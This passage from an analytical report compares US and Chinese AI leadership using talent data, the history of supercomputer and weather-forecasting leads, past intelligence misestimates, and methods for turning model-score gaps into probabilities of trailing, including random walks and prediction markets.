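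Of those 271, 145 (54%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 80 (30%) had at some point been at an American one. Foreign experience was more common in the core of the team than in the rest. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had never been at an institution outside China.

Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", since Hoover found members who had trained in the United States. The description may hold for the core contributors to R1, among whom The Economist found no foreign degrees. The first version of Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 63% of contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

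American institutions helped DeepSeek, but the company could find more than half of its known researchers without them. Cutting off Chinese students would not have stopped DeepSeek from hiring a capable team, although it might have lacked some of its most-cited people.

Hoover also concludes that the United States is failing to retain researchers, because most of the DeepSeek authors who had been there ended up in China. The study can't establish that, because it covers only people who contributed to a Chinese company's papers and so leaves out almost everyone who studied in the United States and stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang provide much better evidence about retention. They started with researchers already in the United States and found that one in ten had left for China.

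### A large supply or a few hundred people?

Many analysts expect China to pull ahead because it produces more graduates. China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States. Daniel Hook, the head of Digital Science, expects this trained workforce to produce many new companies. A larger workforce should also make breakthroughs more likely and help new methods spread. The Economist calculates that, on the trend of the past decade, leading researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. But such trends can't continue for long. If the American share kept falling as fast as Carnegie's figures show for 2022 to 2025, it would reach zero in about 2034.

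Researcher headcount has so far been a weak predictor of which countries have the best models. The gap between China's models and the best ones shrank as its share of researchers grew, but China had more of the leading researchers by 2025 and its models were still behind. The link is even weaker in other countries. Canada has ten times as many AI authors and inventors as the United Arab Emirates (31,450 to 3,090), yet its best model scored only a third as high as the Emirates' on Artificial Analysis's index.

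Defenders of the supply view can reply that researchers take time to have an effect. In Digital Science's data, 47% of China's AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. If many of these students join Chinese developers, the benefits may not appear until the late 2020s.

The opposing view is that a few hundred people with enough compute determine who leads at the frontier. Team sizes support this view. DeepSeek's 356 authors would be 1.4% of the authors at NeurIPS 2025, and The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff. Both countries have many times that number of researchers. If this view is right, compute is the scarce input, and the United States has eight or nine times as much of it per leading researcher.

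A large supply of researchers can still help a small team by giving it more people to choose from. If ability followed the same bell curve in both countries and each picked its best 300 researchers from Digital Science's totals, China's 300 would all be at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and America's at least 2.0. But American companies can also recruit from abroad. At least 15% of the GPT-5 contributors had a degree from a Chinese institution. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, calls this openness to foreign talent the main American advantage and warns that recent policies have narrowed it.

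Even a low rate of departure can hurt a country if a few researchers matter most. Yang Zhilin was one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for China. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3.

The record so far fits the small-team view better, at least for frontier models. The number of trained engineers probably matters more for bringing AI into factories, hospitals and offices, where China's supply is a greater advantage.

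### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do research would make the number of human researchers less important, because a country could add to its research workforce by running more copies of a model. Its compute would limit how many copies it could run.

AI systems that do research could offset China's lead in human researchers. Digital Science counts 51,000 researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. If the United States could run seven times as many AI researchers as China, of equal quality, the two research workforces would be the same size once American AI systems did the work of about 43,000 people and Chinese ones the work of about 6,000. The United States would then have roughly three AI researchers for every human one, and further growth at the same seven-to-one ratio would give it the larger workforce.

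The calculation treats AI systems as substitutes for people, but they may also need people to choose problems, notice mistakes and decide which results to trust. A small number of very good researchers, each directing many AI systems, would then become more valuable, and losing one would do more harm than it does today. If checking the work took many people instead, China's larger number of researchers would remain an advantage for longer.

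## How often did the United States lead in earlier technologies, and how good were the estimates?

The United States has held first place on 38 of the 68 lists of the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993, or 56%. In computer weather forecasting, it led for about 25 years and then fell behind Europe. American estimates of a rival's progress have been badly wrong in both directions. They put the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years too late, and in June 1961 they put the number of Soviet long-range missile launchers at no less than 12 times the actual number.

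Past cases like these can supply a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar situations. The base rate is a useful starting point for a forecast if the situations really are similar.

### First place on the TOP500 list

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's most powerful computers twice a year since June 1993. Operators submit their results on Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations using precise 64-bit arithmetic. The table combines TOP500's history of its leading machines with its later lists. The last column compares each new leader's speed with the previous leader's.

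| Leading country | Lists | Number of lists | Machine that ended the spell | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | June 1993 | 1 | Numerical Wind Tunnel (Japan) | 2.1 |
| Japan | November 1993 | 1 | Paragon (US) | 1.2 |
| United States | June 1994 | 1 | Numerical Wind Tunnel, upgraded (Japan) | 1.2 |
| Japan | November 1994 to November 1996 | 5 | ASCI Red (US) | 2.9 |
| United States | June 1997 to November 2001 | 10 | Earth Simulator (Japan) | 5.0 |
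| Japan | June 2002 to June 2004 | 5 | BlueGene/L (US) | 2.0 |
| United States | November 2004 to June 2010 | 12 | Tianhe-1A (China) | 1.5 |
| China | November 2010 | 1 | K computer (Japan) | 3.2 |
| Japan | June to November 2011 | 2 | Sequoia (US) | 1.6 |
| United States | June to November 2012 | 2 | Tianhe-2 (China) | 1.9 |
| China | June 2013 to November 2017 | 10 | Summit (US) | 1.3 |
| United States | June 2018 to November 2019 | 4 | Fugaku (Japan) | 2.8 |
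| Japan | June 2020 to November 2021 | 4 | Frontier (US) | 2.5 |
| United States | June 2022 to November 2025 | 8 | LineShine (China) | 1.2 |
| China | June 2026 onwards | 2 so far | Still first | |

Japan led 17 lists (25%) and China 13 (19%), so the United States or an ally was first on 81% of them. American spells in first place lasted between six months and six years, and each ended when another country switched on or upgraded a single machine, usually with public funding. LineShine kept its place in November 2026, when TOP500 (2026) reported no changes in the top ten.

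The size of a lead was a poor guide to how long it would last. Japan's Earth Simulator was about five times as fast as the American machine it displaced from first place, and Japan stayed first for five TOP500 lists. China stayed first for ten lists after Tianhe-2 took the lead, although that machine was less than twice as fast as the one it displaced.

The lists also show no sign that the leading country has an advantage five years later. The United States led 30 lists for which the leader five years later is known, and it was first again on 15 of them. Of the 28 lists that another country led, the United States was first five years later on 19. The five-year periods overlap, so these are far fewer than 58 independent tests.

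If the count leaves out Japan and compares only the best American and Chinese machines, the United States was ahead on 53 of 68 lists, or 78%. These include 15 lists that Japan led. The only other lists that Japan led were in 2011, when China's Tianhe-1A was second and America's Jaguar third, as TOP500's *Highlights* (2011) recorded for that November.

### The machines China did not submit

China had 228 systems on the November 2019 list and 18 on the November 2026 list. Much of that fall reflects a change in reporting. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States restricted trade with some Chinese supercomputing organisations. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit.

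DatacenterDynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* reported that two Chinese machines had appeared in provisional results in 2019, at about 260 and 315 petaflops, before they were withdrawn. America's Summit led that year with 148.6 petaflops. In November 2021 David Kahaner, who runs a programme that follows Asian technology, said that the Chinese machine Tianhe-3 had reached 1.3 exaflops (1,300 petaflops) on Linpack. That was about three times the speed of Japan's Fugaku, then the official leader, and faster than any of Frontier's results until late 2024.

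The next table shows how much these reports matter, assuming that the faster of the two withdrawn machines was available from November 2019 and Tianhe-3 from November 2021.

| Method of counting | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First places, published lists | 38 (56%) | 13 (19%) | 17 (25%) |
| First places, adding the reported machines | 32 (47%) | 20 (29%) | 16 (24%) |
| Best American against best Chinese machine, published lists | 53 (78%) | 15 (22%) | Not counted |
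| The same, adding the reported machines | 43 (63%) | 25 (37%) | Not counted |

The reports are second-hand, though several sources confirmed the main details of the 2021 machines to the trade publication HPCwire. If the reports are right, the published record overstates the American share of first places by nine percentage points and wrongly shows the United States leading from 2022 to mid-2024.

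American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google also rarely enter their largest AI systems in the TOP500, according to *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thought that LineShine wouldn't be in the top five if they did. LineShine also has no specialised AI chips. On a test with the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, it reached 7.9 exaflops and came fourth, while America's El Capitan reached 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). First place on the TOP500 is now a bad measure of computing power for AI, though it is a fair measure of government-style scientific computing.

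### Weather forecasting: a lead lost to allies

Computer weather forecasting began with an American demonstration in 1950. A team including the meteorologist Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann ran a simplified model of the atmosphere on ENIAC, an early electronic computer funded by the US Army. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. In *The First Compute Arms Race*, Yang (2025) attributes the American lead that followed to computers, capable institutions and talent. In 1953 the Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy set up a joint forecasting unit, which installed an IBM 701 and began issuing regular forecasts in 1955. By 1960 computer forecasts were starting to beat those made by human forecasters.

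| Country | First computer for weather forecasting | Regular computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |

Sweden was first partly because it built its own computers. It had planned to buy American ones, but in 1948 the State Department signalled that it would tightly control their export. The meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby had also returned from the United States and brought foreign colleagues to Stockholm. Japan had talent but little money, and almost a dozen of its young researchers moved to American universities.

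Yang sees a strong link between the dates in the two columns. Five countries provide only weak evidence for this, and Britain doesn't fit, since it had its own computer for six years before it issued regular forecasts. Its computer ran 300 operations a second, compared with 12,000 for Japan's. The head of its research programme was also unenthusiastic about replacing human forecasters. In 1965 a new director ordered the change within a month of arriving, although staff objected that they needed another six to 12 months.

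The United States stayed ahead in computer weather forecasting for about a quarter of a century, according to *U.S. Numerical Weather Prediction* (Mass, 2013). Cliff Mass, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, has long campaigned to reform American forecasting. The main challenger was the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which eighteen countries founded to pool their scientists and computers. ECMWF says it has issued regular forecasts since August 1979.

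The difference became famous in October 2012, when the European model predicted days before the American one that Hurricane Sandy would turn towards the US coast. Climate Central traced the American model's weakness partly to years of decisions at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was short of money and dealing with delayed satellite programmes. Mass (2019) told Congress in *A Task of EPIC Proportions* that NOAA's global model was then third or fourth in the world, behind the European and British models and often the Canadian one.

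Yang points out that the United States owned the world's largest supercomputers in early 2025, but they belonged to the Department of Energy. The European forecasters had a 30-petaflop machine, while NOAA had an 8-petaflop one. Mass (2024) also blames the division of American work among five agencies, each with its own model and too few resources. The two explanations are compatible, because a country with more computing power and more scientists in total can still lose to one well-funded centre.

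The lead may be changing again. Chen (2025), who lists a NOAA affiliation, still calls the European model the world leader but finds that the American model's gap with it in hurricane forecasts has shrunk substantially. Mass complained in December 2024 that ECMWF had an AI forecasting system in regular use and NOAA did not. NOAA introduced its own a year later. Yang thinks Google DeepMind probably leads in AI forecasting, which again raises the question of whether to count its work as British or American.

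### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and American officials disagreed widely about how long the Soviet Union would need to build one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the government's wartime science, wrote in 1944 that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to take as long as 20 years.

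Intelligence agencies gave dates in between. In October 1946 the forerunner of the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion five days later, but a CIA memorandum of 20 September repeated the mid-1950 and mid-1953 dates, evidently because its analysts had not heard about the evidence.

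The most probable date was therefore almost four years too late. The estimated lag was eight years, when it was actually just over four. Even the earliest date, which should have allowed for nearly every possibility, was about ten months too late.

The main cause was poor evidence. The analysts had almost no sources inside the Soviet project, so they reasoned from American experience and from an estimate of the Soviet uranium supply that was too low. Soviet teams had taken about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide from occupied Germany, and mines in Eastern Europe supplied more. The analysts also didn't know that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow details of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

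Groves had a personal stake in a long estimate because he had led an effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. His forecast assumed that the effort had succeeded. Bush and Conant came much closer by asking the simpler question of how long a capable country would need to build a bomb once it knew that one was possible.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. This time American intelligence overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build up its forces. It concluded in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have its first ten ICBMs ready in 1959 and 500 within two or three years after that. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

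| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| June 1961, main estimate | 50 to 100 |
| June 1961, Air Force dissent | About 120 |
| September 1961, after new satellite photographs | 10 to 25 |
| Historians' later figure | About 4 |

The United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite in August 1960. As coverage grew, analysts saw that most of the Soviet missile bases they had expected did not exist. The United States had several dozen ICBMs by the end of 1961, so the missile gap was in its favour.

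Before the satellites, U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it stopped after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The analysts filled the gap by estimating how many missiles Soviet factories could build. That number was a reasonable worst case for a military planner, but it became the forecast of how many the Soviet Union would build. Soviet leaders had built very few of their first ICBM, which was huge and slow to fuel, and were waiting for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

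The estimates also tended to follow each service's interests. In June 1961 the Air Force, which operated America's bombers and long-range missiles, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought the Soviet Union had only a few launchers. People can sincerely choose the number that suits their organisation when the evidence is consistent with anything from four to 120 launchers.

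No single correction would have fixed both failures. Doubling the estimated speed of Soviet progress, for example, would have reduced the error in 1949 but increased it in 1961.

### Can these rates be applied to AI?

The best reason to look at earlier technologies is that an unbroken lead can look permanent while it lasts. By June 2010, the United States had held the top spot on 12 TOP500 supercomputer lists in a row, but a Chinese machine took it that November. American models have held the top score on Epoch AI's index for its entire record, which covers less than four years. Someone who saw only that record might put the chance of an American lead in 2031 near 100%. The TOP500 history is a good reason to choose a lower number, but it isn't enough to determine what that number should be.

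The 68 lists contain only 15 spells, three of them Chinese, and one of those three is still running. That is too few changes to give a forecaster a precise probability of a Chinese lead, even if the count of lists is exact.

It was also easier for a government to buy first place in supercomputing than it is in AI. One large order could put a country on top for years, because rivals took a long time to plan, pay for and build a faster machine. In AI, several American companies release new models every few months. A Chinese developer has to beat all of them, and may hold first place only until one of them releases a better model. This makes a long Chinese lead less likely than China's first place on the ten lists from 2013 to 2017 would suggest, unless China gains a lasting advantage in something that all the American companies need.

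AI technology also spreads faster than earlier technologies did. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American bomb, and Europe took decades to pass the United States in weather forecasting, while China's average lag on Epoch AI's index is seven months. A short lag leaves the leader less time to recover from a mistake. But it doesn't show that the follower will get ahead, because a follower can catch up by copying what the leader has already built, as Soviet scientists did with the American bomb.

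The choice of series affects the estimate more than any of these adjustments, just as the choice of indicators does when estimating the share of fields in which a country leads. The United States was first on 56% of all TOP500 lists, but on only 14 of the 33 lists (42%) since China first led in November 2010. Against China alone, the figure for the whole period is 78%. In weather forecasting, 25 years of US leadership since 1955 would be about 35% of the time, and the countries that overtook the United States were allies.

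The two intelligence failures are also a selective sample, remembered because the errors were so large, so they can't show how often such estimates are wrong. They are more useful for identifying which evidence to distrust. Anyone can download and test many Chinese models, which provides better evidence than analysts had about Soviet bombs or missiles. Smuggled chips and unreleased models are closer to the Soviet cases, because outsiders must infer them from scattered reports. The 1949 failure is a reason to allow for a rival having more supplies than anyone has traced, and the 1961 failure is a reason not to assume that it has built everything it could.

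## How can the odds of leading or trailing be calculated?

The lead in earlier technologies changed too rarely to give a precise probability, so forecasters use trend lines, models, simulations and judgement. For example, if a country leads its rival by 8 points and the gap typically changes by 5 points a year, a simple model gives the leader about a 13% chance of being behind in two years and a 26% chance of falling behind at some time before then. In May 2026, traders on a prediction market put the chance that a Chinese company would have the top AI model at the end of the year at 8%.

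### Extending a trend line

The simplest method is to draw a line through each country's past scores and extend it. CAISI fitted its lines by least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the scores.

If the leader is g points ahead and gains a points a year while the follower gains b, the follower catches up after g / (b − a) years. With a gap of 8 points, a follower that gains 17 points a year to the leader's 14 catches up in two years and eight months. If it gains 15, it needs eight years. A small error in either rate can therefore move the catch-up date by several years.

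The method also assumes that the recent pace will continue, which did not hold for China in 2025. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 139.3 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3, released on 25 July, scored 145.3, a gain of 11.6 points a year. A line through those two models reaches 150.3 at the end of December, but the best Chinese score was still 145.3, five points lower. By 20 April 2026 the line had reached 153.8, and Kimi K2.6 came out that day with 151.6 on a later edition of the index. The forecast was then only about two points too high, because Chinese progress came in jumps.

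A trend line gives a date but no probability. The formula that converts a compute advantage into months has the same limitation.

### A random walk

In a random walk, the gap moves up or down by an unpredictable amount in each period, and past moves don't affect later ones. The analyst chooses a starting gap, a drift (the average change per year) and a volatility (the standard deviation of one year's change). As an illustration, not an estimate for the United States and China, the leader might start 8 points ahead, with no drift and a volatility of 5 points a year. The gap would then change by less than 5 points in about two years out of three.

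Over two years, some of the random changes cancel out. Their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to 25 + 25 = 50, so the standard deviation over two years is √50, or about 7.1 points. The leader ends up behind only if it loses more than 8 points, or 1.13 standard deviations.

The function Φ (phi) turns that distance into a probability. It gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is about 16% and Φ(−2) is about 2%. In this case:

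chance of being behind after two years = Φ(−8 / (5√2)) = Φ(−1.13) ≈ 13%

The chance that the leader falls behind at some point during the two years is about 26%, twice the chance that it ends the period behind. Once the gap reaches zero, it is equally likely to rise or fall, so half of the possible histories in which it reaches zero end with the old leader behind and half end with it back in front. Every history that ends with the leader behind must pass through zero, so for each one there is another in which the leader fell behind and recovered.

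The right figure for a planner depends on how being behind would cause harm. A government whose project needs the best model on one particular day, two years away, should use the 13%. If an enemy could exploit even a short lead, for example by attacking computer networks, the 26% is more relevant. For harm that builds up day by day, such as lost sales, the average share of time spent behind is the better guide. In this illustration it is 5.6%, or about six weeks in two years.

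If the lead shrinks by 3 points a year, the expected gap after two years is 2 points. The chance of being behind at that time rises to Φ(−2 / (5√2)), about 39%, and the chance of having been behind at some moment during the two years is about 55%. The doubling rule no longer works, because a gap that has reached zero is more likely to keep falling than to recover.

| Yearly volatility | No drift: behind after two years | No drift: behind at some moment | Lead shrinks by 3 points a year: behind after two years | Lead shrinks by 3 points a year: behind at some moment |
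|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3% | 6% | 32% | 42% |
| 5 points | 13% | 26% | 39% | 55% |
| 8 points | 24% | 48% | 43% | 66% |

A volatility of 5 may be too low for the real gap. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, the American lead over China grew from 2.2 points on 25 July 2025 to 8.7 on 18 November. With a volatility of 5, a change that large in under four months would happen only about 2% of the time. Those months stand out for their large change, so they aren't a fair sample, but the table's last row is worth considering as well as the middle one.

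The random walk also doesn't pull the gap back toward a normal level. In the driftless illustration, the chance of being behind rises to 31% after ten years and approaches 50% in the long run. Real gaps may behave differently, since followers copy leaders and leaders hurry when a rival comes close. If the gap kept returning to 8 points, with a standard deviation of 4, the chance of trailing on any distant date would stay near 2%. Less than four years of scores is too little to tell which description is right, and the choice matters more for longer forecasts.

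### Simulation with uncertain inputs

A random walk treats the starting gap, drift and volatility as known. In a simulation, a computer draws each of them from a range, plays out one possible history and repeats this thousands of times. The share of histories in which the leader ends up behind is the estimated probability that it will trail. The analyst must choose the ranges and decide which inputs tend to move together, such as a country's chip supply and how fast its models improve.

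If the starting lead of 8 points has a standard error of 3 points, the chance of being behind after two years rises from 13% to 15%. If the drift is also uncertain, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points a year, the chance rises to 21%. After five years, the chance is 34% with both kinds of uncertainty and 24% with neither. Uncertain drift matters more over time because random changes partly cancel, while an error in the drift pushes the forecast in the same direction every year.

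The Bayesian version of Epoch AI's index provides a range of plausible scores for each model, which a simulation can use in place of a single starting gap. But a narrow range doesn't guarantee a stable answer. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a forum post, used a similar method to estimate when AI would pass various levels of human ability. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the dates by a few months to years. A single run could easily have missed one of the two solutions.

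Forecasts of compute depend heavily on the starting point. Europe 2031 projects that China's share of the world's AI compute will grow from 11% to 15% by 2031. It puts Europe at 5% and other countries at 11%, which leaves just under 70% for the United States. Because the American share is the remainder, an error in any other share changes it too. China's starting share of 11% is measured in electrical power, which overstates its position because Chinese chips are less efficient. Europe 2031 puts that share at about 5% when measured in H100-equivalents. An analyst would need a range for each of these numbers to turn the projection into odds.

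### How release dates change the leader

The public ranking can change even when the same country always has the better model in its laboratories. Suppose the best models in countries A and B both improve by 14 points a year, and B is always three months behind A. Each country releases its best model twice a year, A on 1 January and 1 July, and B on 1 June and 1 December.

B's June model is as good as the one A had in its laboratory on 1 March, so it beats A's January release by about 2.3 points. A month later, A releases a model that is 4.7 points better than B's. The same happens in December. B therefore leads for two months a year, and the top place changes hands four times, although A stays three months ahead in the laboratory throughout.

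In this example B can take the lead only if it releases a model more than three months after A's latest one. With six months between each country's releases and B's dates falling at random in A's cycle, the average share of time B leads is:

(1 − lag / time between releases)² / 2 = (1 − 3/6)² / 2 = 12.5%

If A has several companies that together set a new record at least every three months, B never leads. The four American records on Epoch AI's index between February and June 2026 were four to seven weeks apart, much less than China's lag on that index, which helps explain why China hasn't led there. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Kimi K3's lag was only five to seven weeks, so a short Chinese lead there would have needed much less luck with timing.

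A forecaster should also be careful about changing the odds much after one release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after K3's launch, but by mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index. A release is informative when it beats the score the trend predicted for that date, not simply because it is newer than the rival's last model.

### More rivals and more measures

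A leader with several rivals is more likely to trail one of them. If it has a chance p of trailing each of n rivals, and the contests are independent, the chance of trailing at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rival has a 13% chance of being ahead of the leader and the contests are independent, the chance that at least one rival is ahead is 24% with two rivals and 50% with five. Real contests aren't independent, because a bad year for the leader helps all its rivals at once. With five rivals, the chance could range from 13%, if all five results always went the same way, to 65%, if no two rivals were ever ahead together.

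Distant rivals add very little to the chance that the United States will lose first place. France's best model scored less than half as much as the best American model in November 2026, so including France hardly changes that chance. Treating Gemini as British would change it much more.

More companies on the leader's own side have the opposite effect. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Arena's ratings were 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI, compared with 1,449 for Alibaba and 1,424 for DeepSeek. Without Anthropic's model, the best American rating would have been only 8 points lower.

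Adding measures raises a country's chance of trailing on at least one, just as adding rivals raises its chance of trailing at least one of them. If a country has a 13% chance of trailing on each of five independent measures, its chance of trailing on at least one is about even. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described a three-way race in October in which Anthropic led on Artificial Analysis's index and Google led on Arena. Countries can also lead on one measure and trail on another. K3, for example, led in front-end coding but trailed in the cybersecurity tests by UK AISI / CAISI. Anyone who searches enough rankings will probably find one with a Chinese model on top, so forecasters should name the ranking they will use before seeing the results.

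### Odds from traders and experts

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if an event happens. A price of eight cents for a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 8%. This assumes that traders are well informed and that enough of them are willing to correct a bad price.

Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* gave odds of 8% on 20 May 2026. The contract uses Arena's ratings, and a tie does not count as a Chinese win. A separate contract on Accrue, *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, stood at 1.9% on 4 June, but little money backed those odds, with only $72 traded in the previous day. No Chinese model had reached first place overall by the deadline, as traders had expected.

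The prices of the two contracts are hard to compare because, according to Accrue, a tie was enough for a "Yes" in the June contract. The June contract also covers first place "by" a date, which seems to include any earlier day, while the December contract depends on one check. If the 1.9% chance for those 26 days had applied to every similar period until the end of the year, the chance of a Chinese lead at some point would have been about 14%, a little under double the 8% for the end of the year. A driftless random walk would give a similar ratio, but the match could be a coincidence because the rules differ and there was so little trading.

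Traders and experts can disagree widely about the same question. On the exchange Kalshi, traders can bet on which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking on 31 December 2026. In August they gave Anthropic nearly 60%, while a panel of eight experts had a median of 35% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Seven of the eight experts thought a new OpenAI coding model was the likeliest event to change the order. Nobody had bid on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu, but China's chance may still be above zero because the panel gave 9.5% to companies without a contract.

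Adding up the odds for a country's companies can also show how secure its lead is when those companies keep changing places. In October, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and Meta 3.5%, 商傳媒 reported. These three American companies had a combined 96.5% chance, so traders were almost certain that an American company would lead, though they were unsure which one.

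A forecast of a score is more useful when it covers the whole range of outcomes. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* showed these odds in April, from a market that uses play money:

| Highest score at the end of 2026 | Odds |
|---|---|
| Below 160 | 4% |
| 160 to 165 | 6% |
| 165 to 170 | 18% |
| 170 to 175 | 28% |
| 175 to 180 | 26% |
| 180 or more | 19% |

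The middle of that distribution is about 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. The best score in early March was 158.6, and adding 14 points a year would have given only 170 by the end of December. The traders have so far done better than this trend line, though a new release or a revision of the index could change the result. To estimate who will lead, one would need a similar distribution for the best Chinese model and an idea of how closely the two models' scores move together.

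### One prediction, two standards

In October 2025, Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", such as LMArena (now Arena) or Artificial Analysis. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) shortened the prediction to a Chinese laboratory topping a global leaderboard.

Before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* required the result to cover broad capability and survive routine updates, and said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) nevertheless lists the prediction as a hit because K3 had reached first place on Arena's web development ranking in July, though it adds that this was not an overall or lasting lead.

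The original wording can support that grade, since the ranking is arguably a major one. By the stricter standard, the prediction had not come true. This affects the forecaster's record because the prediction was one of only two counted as hits among the ten from 2025. Since 2018 the report has graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48% counting only full hits. The predictions didn't include probabilities, so this rate can't show whether the forecaster was overconfident.

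### Matching GPT-5.5 by February 2027

CAISI's results from May 2026 can be used to predict when China will match GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 460 points. At the American pace of about 54 points a month, China would make up those points by early January 2027. At a slower pace of 46 points, it would take ten months from V4 Pro's release, until around February 2027. A slower Chinese pace was a reasonable assumption in May, when The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI saw the gap widening.

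The deadline has not passed, but China probably reached that level early. Raschka matched K3 to GPT-5.5 on the Progress Index in July, about seven months ahead of the projection. K3 was more than four points below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's September list, so whether China had reached that level by then depended on the index and the version of GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results strengthened the case. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June, on three new simulated networks. GPT-5.5 dates from April, so K3.1 Pro had probably reached GPT-5.5's level in cybersecurity too, where V4 Pro had trailed it most. A strict grader would still wait for a score of about 1260 on CAISI's scale.

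The result also supports a simpler forecasting rule, that the lag will stay the same. K3.1 Pro came out about four months after the model it matched, and AISI concluded that the four-to-seven-month gap it had estimated in July had broadly held.

### Wording a forecast so that it can be checked

Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". That could mean that the gap would shrink to a few weeks, or that it would take a few weeks to shrink. Raschka's figure of 93 days in December would be evidence against the first reading but is not relevant to the second.

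A better forecast would be "There is a 10% chance that, at noon UTC on 31 December 2027, the publicly released model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will belong to a company based in China." The forecaster should also specify which edition of the index counts, and what happens if there is a tie or the index no longer exists. Forecasts of a lead at any time during the year, or of a lead lasting at least 30 days, need their own probabilities.

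These details can decide the result. For the end of 2025, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows a contract that settled ties by alphabetical order, so Google would have lost a tie with Alibaba but won one with Tencent. Ownership can also complicate the result. In August the fifth-best model on LiveBench's coding ranking came from the American company Abacus.AI, which had built it by further training the Chinese model Kimi K3. If it had ranked first, a forecast about companies would have counted an American lead, while one about where the underlying model was trained would have counted a Chinese lead.

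A forecast can also be precise but too easy. The forecasting company FutureSearch gave a 90% chance that OpenAI would release a model beyond GPT-5.5 Pro by the end of 2026 that beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on at least two major benchmarks. FutureSearch acknowledged that GPT-5.5 already beat V4 Pro on several benchmarks, so the new model only had to be no worse than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra has almost certainly met the condition, but that is little evidence of the forecaster's skill.

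The Brier score is a common way to grade probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − result)²

A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The 1.9% forecast for June scored 0.0004. Polymarket's 8% forecast will score 0.006 if no Chinese company is first on 31 December, and 0.85 if one is. It would take roughly a hundred separate forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose 8% events happen 8% of the time from one whose 8% events happen 16% of the time. Forecasts of national leads in AI don't provide that many independent tests, because the same few companies and models decide almost all the outcomes.

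## What could widen, close or reverse the American lead?

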